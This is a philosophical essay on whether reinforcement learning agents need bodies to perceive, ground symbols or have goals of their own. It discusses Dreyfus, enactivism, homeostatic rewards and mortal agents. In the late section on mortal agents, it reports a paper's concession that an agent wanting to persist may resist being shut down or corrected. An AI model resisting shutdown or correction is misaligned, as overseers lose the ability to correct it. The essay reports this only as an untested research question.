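The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the best-known critics of artificial intelligence, called reinforcement learning "a small step in the right direction" in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He gives it two advantages over supervised learning. The learner needs only feedback from the world, not a teacher who knows the correct action, and it adapts by itself when conditions change. He mentions a backgammon program that reached the level of a good tournament player after playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

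His objection is about generalisation:

1. A learner can handle a new situation only by treating it as similar to earlier ones.
2. Any two situations are alike in countless ways, and experience alone does not show which ones matter.
3. In people, the brain, the body and its needs narrow down the possibilities.
4. A learner without these is therefore very unlikely to find the similarities that people find, or to learn human skills.

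Dreyfus illustrates the second premise with a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army project. A neural network learned to tell apart photographs of a forest with and without tanks. It also did well on photographs outside its training set, but then failed on a new batch. The photographers had taken the original tank pictures on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows, which fitted its training data just as well as detecting tanks.

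Reinforcement learning removes the teacher but does not solve this problem. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes how people avoid it. The innate structure of the brain limits the possible responses. The body affects the order of experiences, since people notice things within reach early and often. People also group situations and responses that bring them closer to satisfaction, whereas in reinforcement learning the researcher defines success. Dreyfus predicts that a network with no front or back, no preferred way of moving and no emotional response to failure would look "hopelessly stupid" to us.

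Dreyfus saw a similar difficulty in deciding which facts are relevant. For example, a baseball manager might consider a substitute who has a lower batting average than the current batter, but a higher one in day games and a lower one against left-handed pitchers. The manager needs to know what kind of situation this is to tell which of these facts matter, but can identify the situation only by knowing which facts matter. Dreyfus doubted that a program could learn this from statistics, because a fact may matter only in combination with others. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and over a billion possible sets of answers to all 30.

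Neural networks have since learned useful combinations without counting each one separately. Language models have no bodies, yet they usually group everyday things much as people do, and GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Dreyfus's prediction about disembodied networks was wrong, at least for those trained on human text.

A defender could reply that these models got their sense of similarity from us, since the text they learned from was written by people with bodies, who group chairs with stools rather than with other objects of the same weight. Ghasemipour and colleagues' simulated tests offer some support, since the learned rewards were much more useful after training on images and text from the web. But if a learner can get human similarities from human data, it doesn't need a human body to find them. The defender is left with the narrower claim that a learner with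 neither our bodies nor our data would probably generalise differently from us.

AlphaZero mastered Go without a body or needs of its own. This doesn't contradict Dreyfus, who makes an exception for games because their rules settle what counts as success. Results on *Montezuma's Revenge* suggest that even games can be difficult for such agents, since Go-Explore did far better when people specified which features of the game mattered.

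### Seeing as a skill

Dreyfus's objection concerns what a learner makes of its experience. Others ask whether a system without movement has perceptual experience at all. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) describes seeing as a way of exploring the world that depends on *sensorimotor contingencies*, the rules by which movement changes sensation. When you walk forward, the image on your retina expands, and when you blink, it disappears.

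Movement affects hearing differently from sight. If your ears are 17 cm apart, a sound from directly to your right reaches your right ear about half a millisecond before your left. The delay shrinks to zero as you turn to face the source, and blinking doesn't change what you hear.

O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has scrambled its cables. The engineers no longer know which lights belong to the cameras or which levers move the arms, but they can find out by pressing buttons and watching what changes. Similarly, nerve signals are visual because of how they change when the body moves, not because they carry a label marking them as visual.

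Applied to machines, the theory gives this argument:

1. To perceive is to exercise a practical mastery of how movement changes sensation.
2. A system that only receives data makes no movements, so it can't exercise this mastery.
3. Such a system therefore doesn't perceive, however accurately it labels images.

This counts against an image classifier, but a reinforcement learning agent with a movable camera may well meet the requirement. O'Regan and Noë's example of mastery is a missile guidance system. When the missile turns left, the target shifts right in its sights, and when the missile slows down, the target looks smaller. A working system adjusts for both changes. They add that a creature "or a machine for that matter" must also use its mastery in thought and planning to have visual awareness.

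An agent that plans with a learned world model comes close to this, because it predicts how each action will change what it observes. The model doesn't need to be a detailed inner picture, which O'Regan and Noë would object to because they argue that the outside world serves as its own representation. MuZero's model, for example, can leave out anything that doesn't affect play.

The evidence for the theory comes from people. For example, vibrators that convey a camera's image to the skin can apparently give a blind person something like visual experience. In *What it is like to see*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) also say their theory predicts *change blindness*, the tendency to miss large changes in a scene when something interrupts the view. Blackmore (2001) proposed further tests in *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*. Results like these can show how human vision works,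 but they can't rule out that a machine might see in some other way.

### Do sensors give symbols a meaning?

A robot could use its camera skilfully and still, perhaps, not know what the word "cup" means. Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), illustrates the difficulty with someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more words, and none leads to a thing. His argument goes roughly as follows:

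1. A pure symbol system manipulates symbols by their shapes, and its rules connect them only to other symbols.
2. These connections can't give the symbols a meaning for the system itself. Any meaning they have comes from people who interpret them, as with the words in a book.
3. Human thoughts have meaning for the thinker.
4. So human thought can't consist of symbol manipulation alone.

*Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity* (Harnad, 1995) argues against computationalism, which it describes as the view that mental states are computational states. On that view, building a mind means finding the right program.

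For Harnad, a system with a camera must also be able to pick out the things that its symbols refer to, because a camera image has meaning only for someone who interprets it. He proposes that the system store copies of the shapes that objects project onto its sensors, which would let it tell two horses apart. It would also learn, perhaps with a neural network, to detect the features that separate horses from everything else, and "horse" would name whatever triggers this detector. Other words could then get their meaning from descriptions. For example, a system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a striped horse.

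Rewards could help with this. A robot rewarded for putting cups, but not bowls, on a shelf has to learn which features distinguish them. The robots that practised with a plastic banana likewise adapted to how it moved as well as to how people had labelled it.

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument challenges even this. Searle imagined himself in a room with a set of rules for answering messages in Chinese. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would understand none of the messages. He concluded that a computer running those rules as a program wouldn't understand them either. Critics replied that putting the program in a robot with a camera and arms would connect its symbols to things, an argument known as the *robot reply*.

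Searle answered in 1980 by placing himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules. He also pointed out that the reply concedes something, since it adds causal links to the world and so admits that symbol manipulation isn't sufficient. His answer can be set out in four steps:

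1. A person could carry out the robot's whole program by hand.
2. That person would not understand the symbols, even if some came from a camera and others moved the arms.
3. If the person doesn't understand them by following the program, neither does the robot.
4. So adding sensors and motors to a program doesn't produce understanding.

The third step is the weak point. The person is only one part of the robot, and the whole may understand what a part does not, just as a brain can understand Chinese although no single neuron does. Searle's defenders find it very hard to believe that combining a person with a rulebook and a camera could produce something new that understands. Experiments can't settle this disagreement, because Searle already grants that the robot might behave perfectly.

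### Rafiee and Sutton's assessment

Sutton, a leading developer of reinforcement learning, accepts part of this criticism. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (May 2026) compare the field with *enactive* theories, which treat perceiving and thinking as things a creature does while engaging with its environment. They find a "structural resonance" between the two but warn against calling them equivalent.

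A reinforcement learning agent is most like an embodied learner in its experience, because it gathers its own data and can keep learning from feedback. Rafiee and Sutton connect this to the big world hypothesis, since an agent much smaller than its world has to keep learning. But enactive theorists also expect experience to involve bodily skill and a standard of success for the creature itself, and reinforcement learning captures both much less well.

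Reinforcement learning agents match embodied learners less closely in how they connect perception and action. Most systems still treat perception as a step before action, so the agent receives an observation and then chooses what to do. In enactive theories, moving your head to see something better is part of seeing it. A better view allows a more precise response, which may reveal something new.

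Researchers often treat the body as an implementation detail. Many robots have separate modules for perception, planning and control, and the body just carries out the resulting commands. Rafiee and Sutton contrast this with soft robotics, in which a robot's shape and materials help control its movement. They add that training in simulation or on recorded data removes learning further from real bodily interaction. They also discuss autonomy, including whether an agent's standards of success are its own.

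Rafiee and Sutton take an example from a 2024 paper by Goddu, Noë and Thompson. A system that has watched traffic lights may predict green, yellow and red perfectly, but it "has nothing to fall back on" if the light breaks, or if someone has to stop the traffic or trigger the crossing signal. They call this a difference in kind, not in accuracy, because an enactive system could intervene and explore.

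This is right about some kinds of data. Suppose a system has watched 1,000 cycles of a traffic light in which nobody pressed the pedestrian button. The hypotheses "the button stops the traffic" and "the button does nothing" give these recordings the same probability, so they are not evidence for either one. However, recordings of people pressing the button at random times would let the system tell the two hypotheses apart, even if it had never pressed anything itself.

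So the learner needs data about interventions, but someone else can carry them out. Dreamer 4's world model learned the effects of mouse and keyboard actions from recordings of other people's play. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents by imitation alone, and the agents learned a strategy for experimenting. Rafiee and Sutton have a stronger case when a light fails in a way that no recording covers. Someone then has to try things and see what happens, which a system that can only predict video can't do. A passively trained system might be able to, if it had learned how to investigate and could act.

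### Can anything stand in for a body?

*Functionalists* define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, so they deny that a mind has to be made of any particular material. On this view, an agent in a simulated kitchen could perceive a simulated cup if the cup caused the right internal state, and that state guided the agent's reaching and changed appropriately as the agent moved. Stan Franklin, whom Ziemke quotes, similarly holds that software without a physical body can be intelligent as long as it is an autonomous agent coupled to its environment.

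The granite outcrop example shows that coupling alone isn't enough, so functionalists have to say which causes and effects matter. A detailed answer may again involve the body. If seeing a cup includes being ready to grasp it, only something with a real or simulated hand can see a cup in that sense.

Researchers have also developed ways for an agent to represent the world in terms of its own actions. Rafiee and Sutton list several, including *predictive state representations* and *general value functions*. A predictive state representation describes a situation by the probabilities of what the agent would observe if it took various actions. For the corridor robot, it might include "if I go right, I will receive 10 with probability 0.2".

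A general value function predicts the discounted sum of any signal, which doesn't have to be a reward:

v(s) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … | s, π]

where cₜ is the value of the signal after t steps and π is the policy the prediction is about. Suppose that c is 1 when the robot first touches a wall and 0 otherwise, π is "drive straight ahead", and γ = 0.9. A wall five steps away gives v = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and one 20 steps away gives 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14. If the robot turns to face open space, the value falls. The robot then represents the wall as something it will hit soon if it keeps going, which is close to what O'Regan and Noë mean by a sensorimotor contingency.

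These methods make what an agent perceives depend on what it can do, but the agent still receives each observation before it acts. It is hard to say how much of the enactive criticism still applies, because Rafiee and Sutton leave open what it would mean for perception and action to be more inseparable.

Passively trained models are the most direct evidence that many abilities don't require a body. A language model learns grammar, many facts and much of its programming skill by predicting text. Its usefulness in so many areas is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence needs a body, unless the model can meet that requirement through the bodies of the people who wrote the text.

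Physical skill is different, because knowing what a cup is does not guarantee that a robot can pick one up. RT-2 had learned from web images and text as well as robot data, yet it nearly always failed in AutoRT's office buildings. Robots have done much better after practice, but other robots can do the practising for them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the final policy also worked on robots that had contributed no training data.

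### What experiments could settle

Some of these disagreements are about what systems can do, and others are about which words to use for it:

| Claim | What would count against it | What depends on the meaning of a word |
|---|---|---|
| A learner needs a body and needs like ours to find our similarities | A bodiless learner, trained without human data, groups new objects as people do | Whether a learner that groups them differently is "stupid" |
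| Perceiving is mastery of how movement changes sensation | People see normally without having learned these rules | Whether a machine without this mastery "perceives" |
| A system that only watched can't deal with a broken pattern | After training only on recordings, a system diagnoses a new kind of fault | Whether it "understands" traffic lights |
| Symbols need a grounding in the senses | For the practical part: a system trained only on text recognises objects as soon as it gets a camera | Whether recognising cups gives "cup" a meaning for the system |
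| Sensors don't give a program understanding | Nothing the robot does | Whether the whole robot "understands" |

Dreyfus's claim is the easiest to test, at least in part. He says that our bodies lead us to see symmetric objects as similar. Researchers could train the same network in several simulated bodies, some symmetrical and some not, and check which networks treat mirror images as alike. If the body made no difference, that would count against this part of his explanation. However, Dreyfus also says that people would call a device stupid if it couldn't learn our generalisations, even though detecting shadows is just as legitimate as detecting tanks. That judgement is partly a decision about what to count as intelligence.

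Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a software agent with tools could count as embodied. An agent that operates a computer through its screen can learn that scrolling down moves the text up and that closing a window reveals the one behind it. These rules link its actions to its observations, much as turning left shifts the target in the missile's sights, so on a generous reading of O'Regan and Noë, the agent perceives the screen. But it has no physical body and isn't alive. People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether to call it embodied.

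## Can a reinforcement learning agent have goals of its own?

A cat that can't find food dies. A corridor robot that never finds the reward of 10 just gets a lower score and starts another episode. For many *enactivists*, as defenders of enactive theories are called, this is why the cat has goals of its own and the robot doesn't. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A living thing has to keep producing itself, or it ceases to exist.
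2. Events are therefore good or bad for it, depending on whether they help or hinder this.
3. So its standards of success arise from its own organisation.
4. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't produce itself, and its reward function comes from outside.
5. So nothing is good or bad for the agent itself, and its goals are not its own.

The argument is about *normativity*, the existence of a standard by which an action counts as success or failure for the one who acts. The robot can obviously fail by its designers' standard, but it may not have a standard of its own to fail by.

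### What a living thing has at stake

The first premise owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who discussed a torpedo that senses its target and steers towards it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). The torpedo exists whether or not it is running, but an organism, Jonas wrote, "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) applies this to robots. A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, but an organism whose processes have ceased is no longer a living being.

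Some animals complicate this contrast. A dried-out tardigrade can go years with almost no detectable metabolism, then revive when it gets wet. It seems more natural to say it was the same animal all along than to say, as enactivists could, that it stopped being a living thing and later became one again.

In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described self-production more exactly and called it *autopoiesis*. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. The components keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

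Autopoiesis alone gives a crude standard, because a cell either keeps producing itself or doesn't. An event that weakens the cell without killing it would count as no worse than a harmless one. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) therefore adds *adaptivity*, the capacity to respond to a drift towards the limits of survival before reaching them. Suppose a bacterium needs at least 2 units of stored energy, has 6, and is losing 1 an hour. It is still healthy but will die in about four hours if nothing changes. An adaptive bacterium responds to the decline, perhaps by swimming towards food. The decline then counts as bad for it, and a faster decline would count as worse.

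Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a part that regulates the rest and is partly independent of it, so a basic metabolism isn't enough. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe developments in this area as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps departures from it.

The second premise is easier to doubt than the first. A candle flame also sustains itself, since its heat vaporises wax, which burns and produces more heat. A draught can put the flame out, but we wouldn't normally say that this is bad for the flame. Enactivists can answer that a flame doesn't build a boundary or regulate itself, but it isn't obvious why having these abilities should make whatever would end a thing bad for it. Barrett makes the related criticism that enactivist writing leaves the nature of value ambiguous even after adding adaptivity.

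Froese and Ziemke partly concede this. In a footnote, they say their claim doesn't follow by strict logic and that readers should judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. They also accept that it doesn't explain why being alive feels like anything. Their argument is therefore better read as a proposal about where goals come from than as a proof.

### Judging yourself and setting the standard

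Rafiee and Sutton divide the problem into two questions: does an agent evaluate its own behaviour, and do the criteria come from the agent? They compare several kinds of system:

| System | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | Labels written by people |
| Classical planning program | Only by checking whether a stated goal has been reached | The stated goal |
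| Thermostat or similar controller | Yes, by its present distance from a target | The target, set by people |
| Reinforcement learning agent | Yes, including by delayed consequences | The reward function |
| Agent with an intrinsic reward | Yes, often by its own learning | Less rigidly fixed, but not the agent's own organisation |

An agent that learns values can judge an action without waiting for the end of an episode. After each step, it calculates

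δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is its own estimate of a state's value. If δ is positive, the step went better than the agent expected. Suppose V(s) = 5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent takes a step that costs 1 point but leads to a state with a value of 10. Then δ = −1 + 9 − 5 = 3, so the agent treats a step with a negative reward as a success. Nobody told it that the new state was promising. It learned this from experience, but what it learned to predict was a reward that someone else had defined.

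Rafiee and Sutton's answer to the first question is therefore a partial yes, and their answer to the second is no. Intrinsic rewards don't change the second answer, although they make what an agent values depend more on what it has learned. Two robots rewarded for learning progress may value different rooms because they have learned different things. But neither robot wrote the formula that makes learning progress valuable, and neither needs that formula to keep existing.

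### Animals didn't choose their rewards either

Natural selection gave animals hunger, pain and curiosity, which they did not choose. If a reward from outside can't give an agent goals of its own, animals don't seem to have any either. Sheepdogs strengthen the argument because people deliberately bred them to herd, yet a sheepdog circling a flock still seems to be doing what it wants.

Froese and Ziemke have an answer to this, because their test for life is whether a system is autopoietic now, regardless of where it came from. The sheepdog passes because its body keeps rebuilding itself, no matter who bred its ancestors.

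However, this answer weakens another part of the enactivist case. If it doesn't matter that people shaped the sheepdog's desires, it shouldn't matter in itself that people wrote a robot's reward function. The fourth premise must then depend on its other half, that the agent doesn't produce itself. An artificial system that did produce itself could have goals of its own, even if people had designed it.

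Animals also pursue goals that don't keep them alive. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. If all of a salmon's standards came from the need to stay alive, spawning would be a failure by those standards. An enactivist could reply that self-production makes the salmon able to have goals, while evolution explains which goals it has. This seems to be the best version of the view, but it no longer derives particular goals from self-production.

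Varela also developed the concept of autonomy, which is broader than autopoiesis. He called a system *autonomous* if its processes depend on one another to keep going and together form a recognisable unit. The processes don't have to be chemical, and the concept can apply to nervous and immune systems.

Software might then qualify too. The shopping assistant from earlier had a habit of visiting Amazon, which brought in the data that maintained the habit. This loop is self-sustaining, but it lacks the precariousness that enactivists require, because the assistant's weights remain unchanged on a disk if it stops browsing. The assistant also does nothing to protect the habit from new training data.

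### A reward based on the agent's needs

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives an agent something like bodily needs. In a version that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2014, the designer chooses internal variables, such as energy and temperature, and a set point for each. An action earns a reward for bringing the variables closer to their set points:

r = d(h) − d(h′)

Here h is the internal state before the action, h′ is the state after it, and d measures the distance from the set points.

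Suppose a robot has a set point of 80% for its battery, and each visit to a charging station adds 20 percentage points:

| Charge before | Charge after | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 70% | 90% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 100% | 0 | 20 | −20 |

The same action can be good, neutral or bad depending on the robot's condition, just as a meal is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. If charging always earned a reward of 20, the robot might never leave the station.

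Discounting gives it a reason to act promptly. Starting with distance d₀, its return is

G = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

so maximising the return means keeping the later distances small. If the robot is 30 points short and can close the whole gap in one step, it earns 30 by doing so at once. If it waits one step first, it earns 27 with γ = 0.9. The robot therefore corrects a shortage before its battery runs out, which resembles Di Paolo's adaptivity.

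But the set point is only a number in a program. If a designer changes it from 80% to 20%, the robot will run its battery down to the new level just as reliably. Froese and Ziemke discuss a similar problem with Bourgine and Stewart's hypothetical robot, which has to keep moving around a table without falling off. If an experimenter added a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table, crossing the middle would count as a failure, but it would matter only to the experimenter.

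Froese and Ziemke also reject a more lifelike design, in which Domenico Parisi gave a robot two inputs to represent hunger and thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke regard talk of its desire to drink as metaphorical at best.

Whether a set point meets their objection seems to depend on what happens to the agent when it misses the set point. Crossing the middle of the table does nothing to the robot, while running out of charge stops a robot until someone plugs it in. An animal that gets far too hot dies, and it normally prevents this through its own activity.

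This also answers the earlier question about body temperature. The animal's target temperature reflects a fact about how its body works, so on the enactivist view, keeping warm is the animal's own goal. A set point chosen by a designer could in principle also be a machine's own goal, if the machine maintained itself and the set point reflected a similar fact about how it worked. The battery robot doesn't qualify, because it remains the same robot with or without charge and doesn't rebuild any of its parts. Rewarding an agent for regulating its internal state doesn't make its existence depend on succeeding.

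### Building agents that can die

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose adding some of the missing conditions to the formal framework of reinforcement learning. They begin with two:

- An agent is *sensitive* to its environment if the environment can change its sensors, policy or motors. For example, a simulated robot's vision might get worse when its energy runs low, or its joints might wear out.
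- An agent is *mortal* if it can enter a state in which none of these work and from which nobody will reset it.

Agents in ordinary training are sensitive in a limited way, since rewards change their policies. But the environment usually can't damage their learning algorithm or take away their actions, and episodes end with a reset.

Christov-Moore and colleagues then suggest that a mortal agent should maximise its *empowerment*, a measure of how much its actions can influence future states. In a simple environment without chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within a given time. A robot that can reach eight squares has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a damaged wheel leaves it with only two, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. A dead robot has only one possible future, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximises empowerment over a long period therefore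 has a reason to avoid damage and death without a separate reward for survival.

The paper predicts that agents that preserve their options will generalise better, because doing so would require good causal models of themselves and the world. It also predicts that these agents will care for others, because others' abilities affect what the agents can do. The paper reports no experiments of its own.

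Christov-Moore and colleagues cite supporting results from other researchers. In one study, simulated agents maximised the variety of their future actions and states. Although they had no explicit reward for survival, they went straight to food when their energy was low and explored otherwise.

Another result they cite counts partly against the proposal, because shared vulnerability wasn't enough to produce care in this case. Two agents both had to maintain themselves, but seeing a partner's condition didn't lead an agent to help. An agent helped only when its own drive included how far the partner was from its set points.

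Similarly, being mortal does not guarantee that an agent wants to live. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that the conditions of embodiment make a drive for self-maintenance necessary. But if a mortal agent loses 1 point for every step and gets nothing after death, its best policy is to die immediately, unless it can earn enough to make up for these losses. A designer can prevent this by making empowerment the objective, but then the objective again comes from the designer. Selection could produce a drive to survive without a designer, as it did in animals.

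Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wants to persist may resist being shut down or corrected. But they suggest that powerful agents with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents might accept correction because they share some of our priorities. They have not tested either suggestion.

### An enactive agent in a maze

In *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Hadfi (2018) had already tried to turn enactive ideas into a working program. The experiment compared an enactive agent with one that used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state. Both agents searched for food in a maze of 8 by 10 squares, where 20 new pieces appeared every 200 time steps.

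The enactive agent started each cycle by choosing an *interaction* that it intended to carry out, such as a successful step forward, without receiving the state of the maze. It then tried the interaction and recorded what happened, which might be a failed step into a wall. By remembering which interactions tended to follow one another, it built longer sequences that it could try again.

The enactive agent learned to walk into walls less often. With sequences of only two interactions, its foraging score was between 50 and 60, compared with about 20 for the Q-learning agent when that agent could see only two squares away. The comparison is rough because these limits are not really equivalent. The enactive agent's score fell as its sequences became longer, because longer sequences took a long time to try out and kept it in poor parts of the maze. Hadfi describes its overall performance as poor,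 although choosing half of its interactions at random helped.

Hadfi calls this agent's goals intrinsic because its rewards depend on its own interactions and not on places in the maze. But Hadfi set those rewards by hand, at 10 for a successful step, −1 for a failed one and −0.3 for a turn. None of these rewards was for food. The agent collected food only because it kept walking, and it would have earned just as much reward in the same maze without food.

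The experiment shows that an agent can learn useful patterns in its interactions without access to the maze's state. It provides little evidence about whether an agent can have goals of its own, because the agent did nothing to maintain itself and Hadfi decided what the agent would value.

### Could any program qualify?

Froese and Ziemke don't rule out an artificial system with goals of its own. Their first design principle is that the system must generate its own identity "at some level of description". They don't think adding a reward function, however elaborate, to an ordinary robot can achieve this.

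Johannes Jaeger and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, arguing that organisms differ in kind from algorithms:

1. An algorithm can solve a problem only once the problem is well defined.
2. An organism lives in a world that doesn't come divided into well-defined problems, so it first has to work out what is relevant.
3. No set of formal rules can completely capture this ability.
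4. So the agency of organisms is not fundamentally computational.

The first two premises describe a real difference between animals and most reinforcement learning agents. People usually specify the agent's possible actions, observations and reward before training begins. The agent may learn which details of a screen matter, as MuZero does, but people wrote the training objective that makes them matter.

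The third premise is stronger than this comparison can support. Present agents receive well-defined problems, but that doesn't prove that every possible program needs one. It also isn't clear why a detailed enough simulation of a bacterium's chemistry couldn't reproduce how the bacterium responds to what is relevant. An enactivist could reply that the simulated bacterium still isn't alive, because the computer doesn't depend on the simulated membrane to keep running. That would be a good reply, but it concerns self-production, not the limits of algorithms.

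### Goals that aren't self-made can still be goals

Discussions of this argument often confuse three claims: that an agent's goals aren't self-made, that it has no goals, and that it can't learn well. The case for the first is strong because, in the systems described so far, people wrote the reward or the standard used to select it, and no agent has to maintain the processes it is made of.

Even so, an agent may pursue a goal its designers never specified. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on *CoinRun*, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as going to the coin. The agent hadn't set this goal for itself in the enactivist sense, though. The goal came from a fixed learning rule and levels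 in which the two goals were indistinguishable.

This example also makes it hard to say that the agent has no goals at all, because we need to describe it as heading for the end of the level to explain why it ignores the coin. Patrick Butlin (2024) defends a more general version of this view in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He also argues that systems that use a model to search ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons.

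In an earlier paper, *Machine learning, functions and goals* (2022), Butlin contrasted reinforcement learning agents with supervised learners. A classifier learns to give a better answer to each input. A reinforcement learning agent also learns how its outputs affect what it will encounter next, and uses this to do better over a whole episode. It may open a door only because of what is on the other side. If it plans with a world model and learns that the room is now empty, it can stop opening the door without first practising the new behaviour.

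An enactivist could reply that this is only how the system looks to an observer. We can also describe a thermostat as trying to keep a room warm, and Froese and Ziemke argue that adding an explicit value system merely makes the link between sensors and motors more complex. But the added complexity can matter. Unlike a thermostat, a planning agent compares possible futures and uses its predictions to choose what to do next. Some reinforcement learning agents have goals if that means selecting actions for their expected results. But if having a goal means that success and failure matter to the agent as food matters to a cat, Butlin's argument doesn't show that these agents have goals.

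The claim that such agents can't learn well has the least support. Froese and Ziemke don't make this claim, and they say the missing kind of agency might not matter for engineering. They point out that it is useful for a robot to stay intact when it loses power. AlphaProof learned to prove difficult theorems although it had nothing at stake.

Needs and vulnerability might still improve learning in less predictable settings. Froese and Ziemke cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who suspected that robots were less robust than animals because researchers had missed some general principle of living systems. Researchers could test Christov-Moore and colleagues' prediction about generalisation by training two groups of agents in the same simulator for the same number of steps. One group would have sensors and joints that wear out and need care, while the other would have bodies that never change.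 They could then test both groups with undamaged bodies in an unfamiliar environment, so that the first group's practice with damage gave it no direct advantage. If the first group did better, that would be evidence that vulnerability helps agents learn, whether or not it gives them goals of their own.
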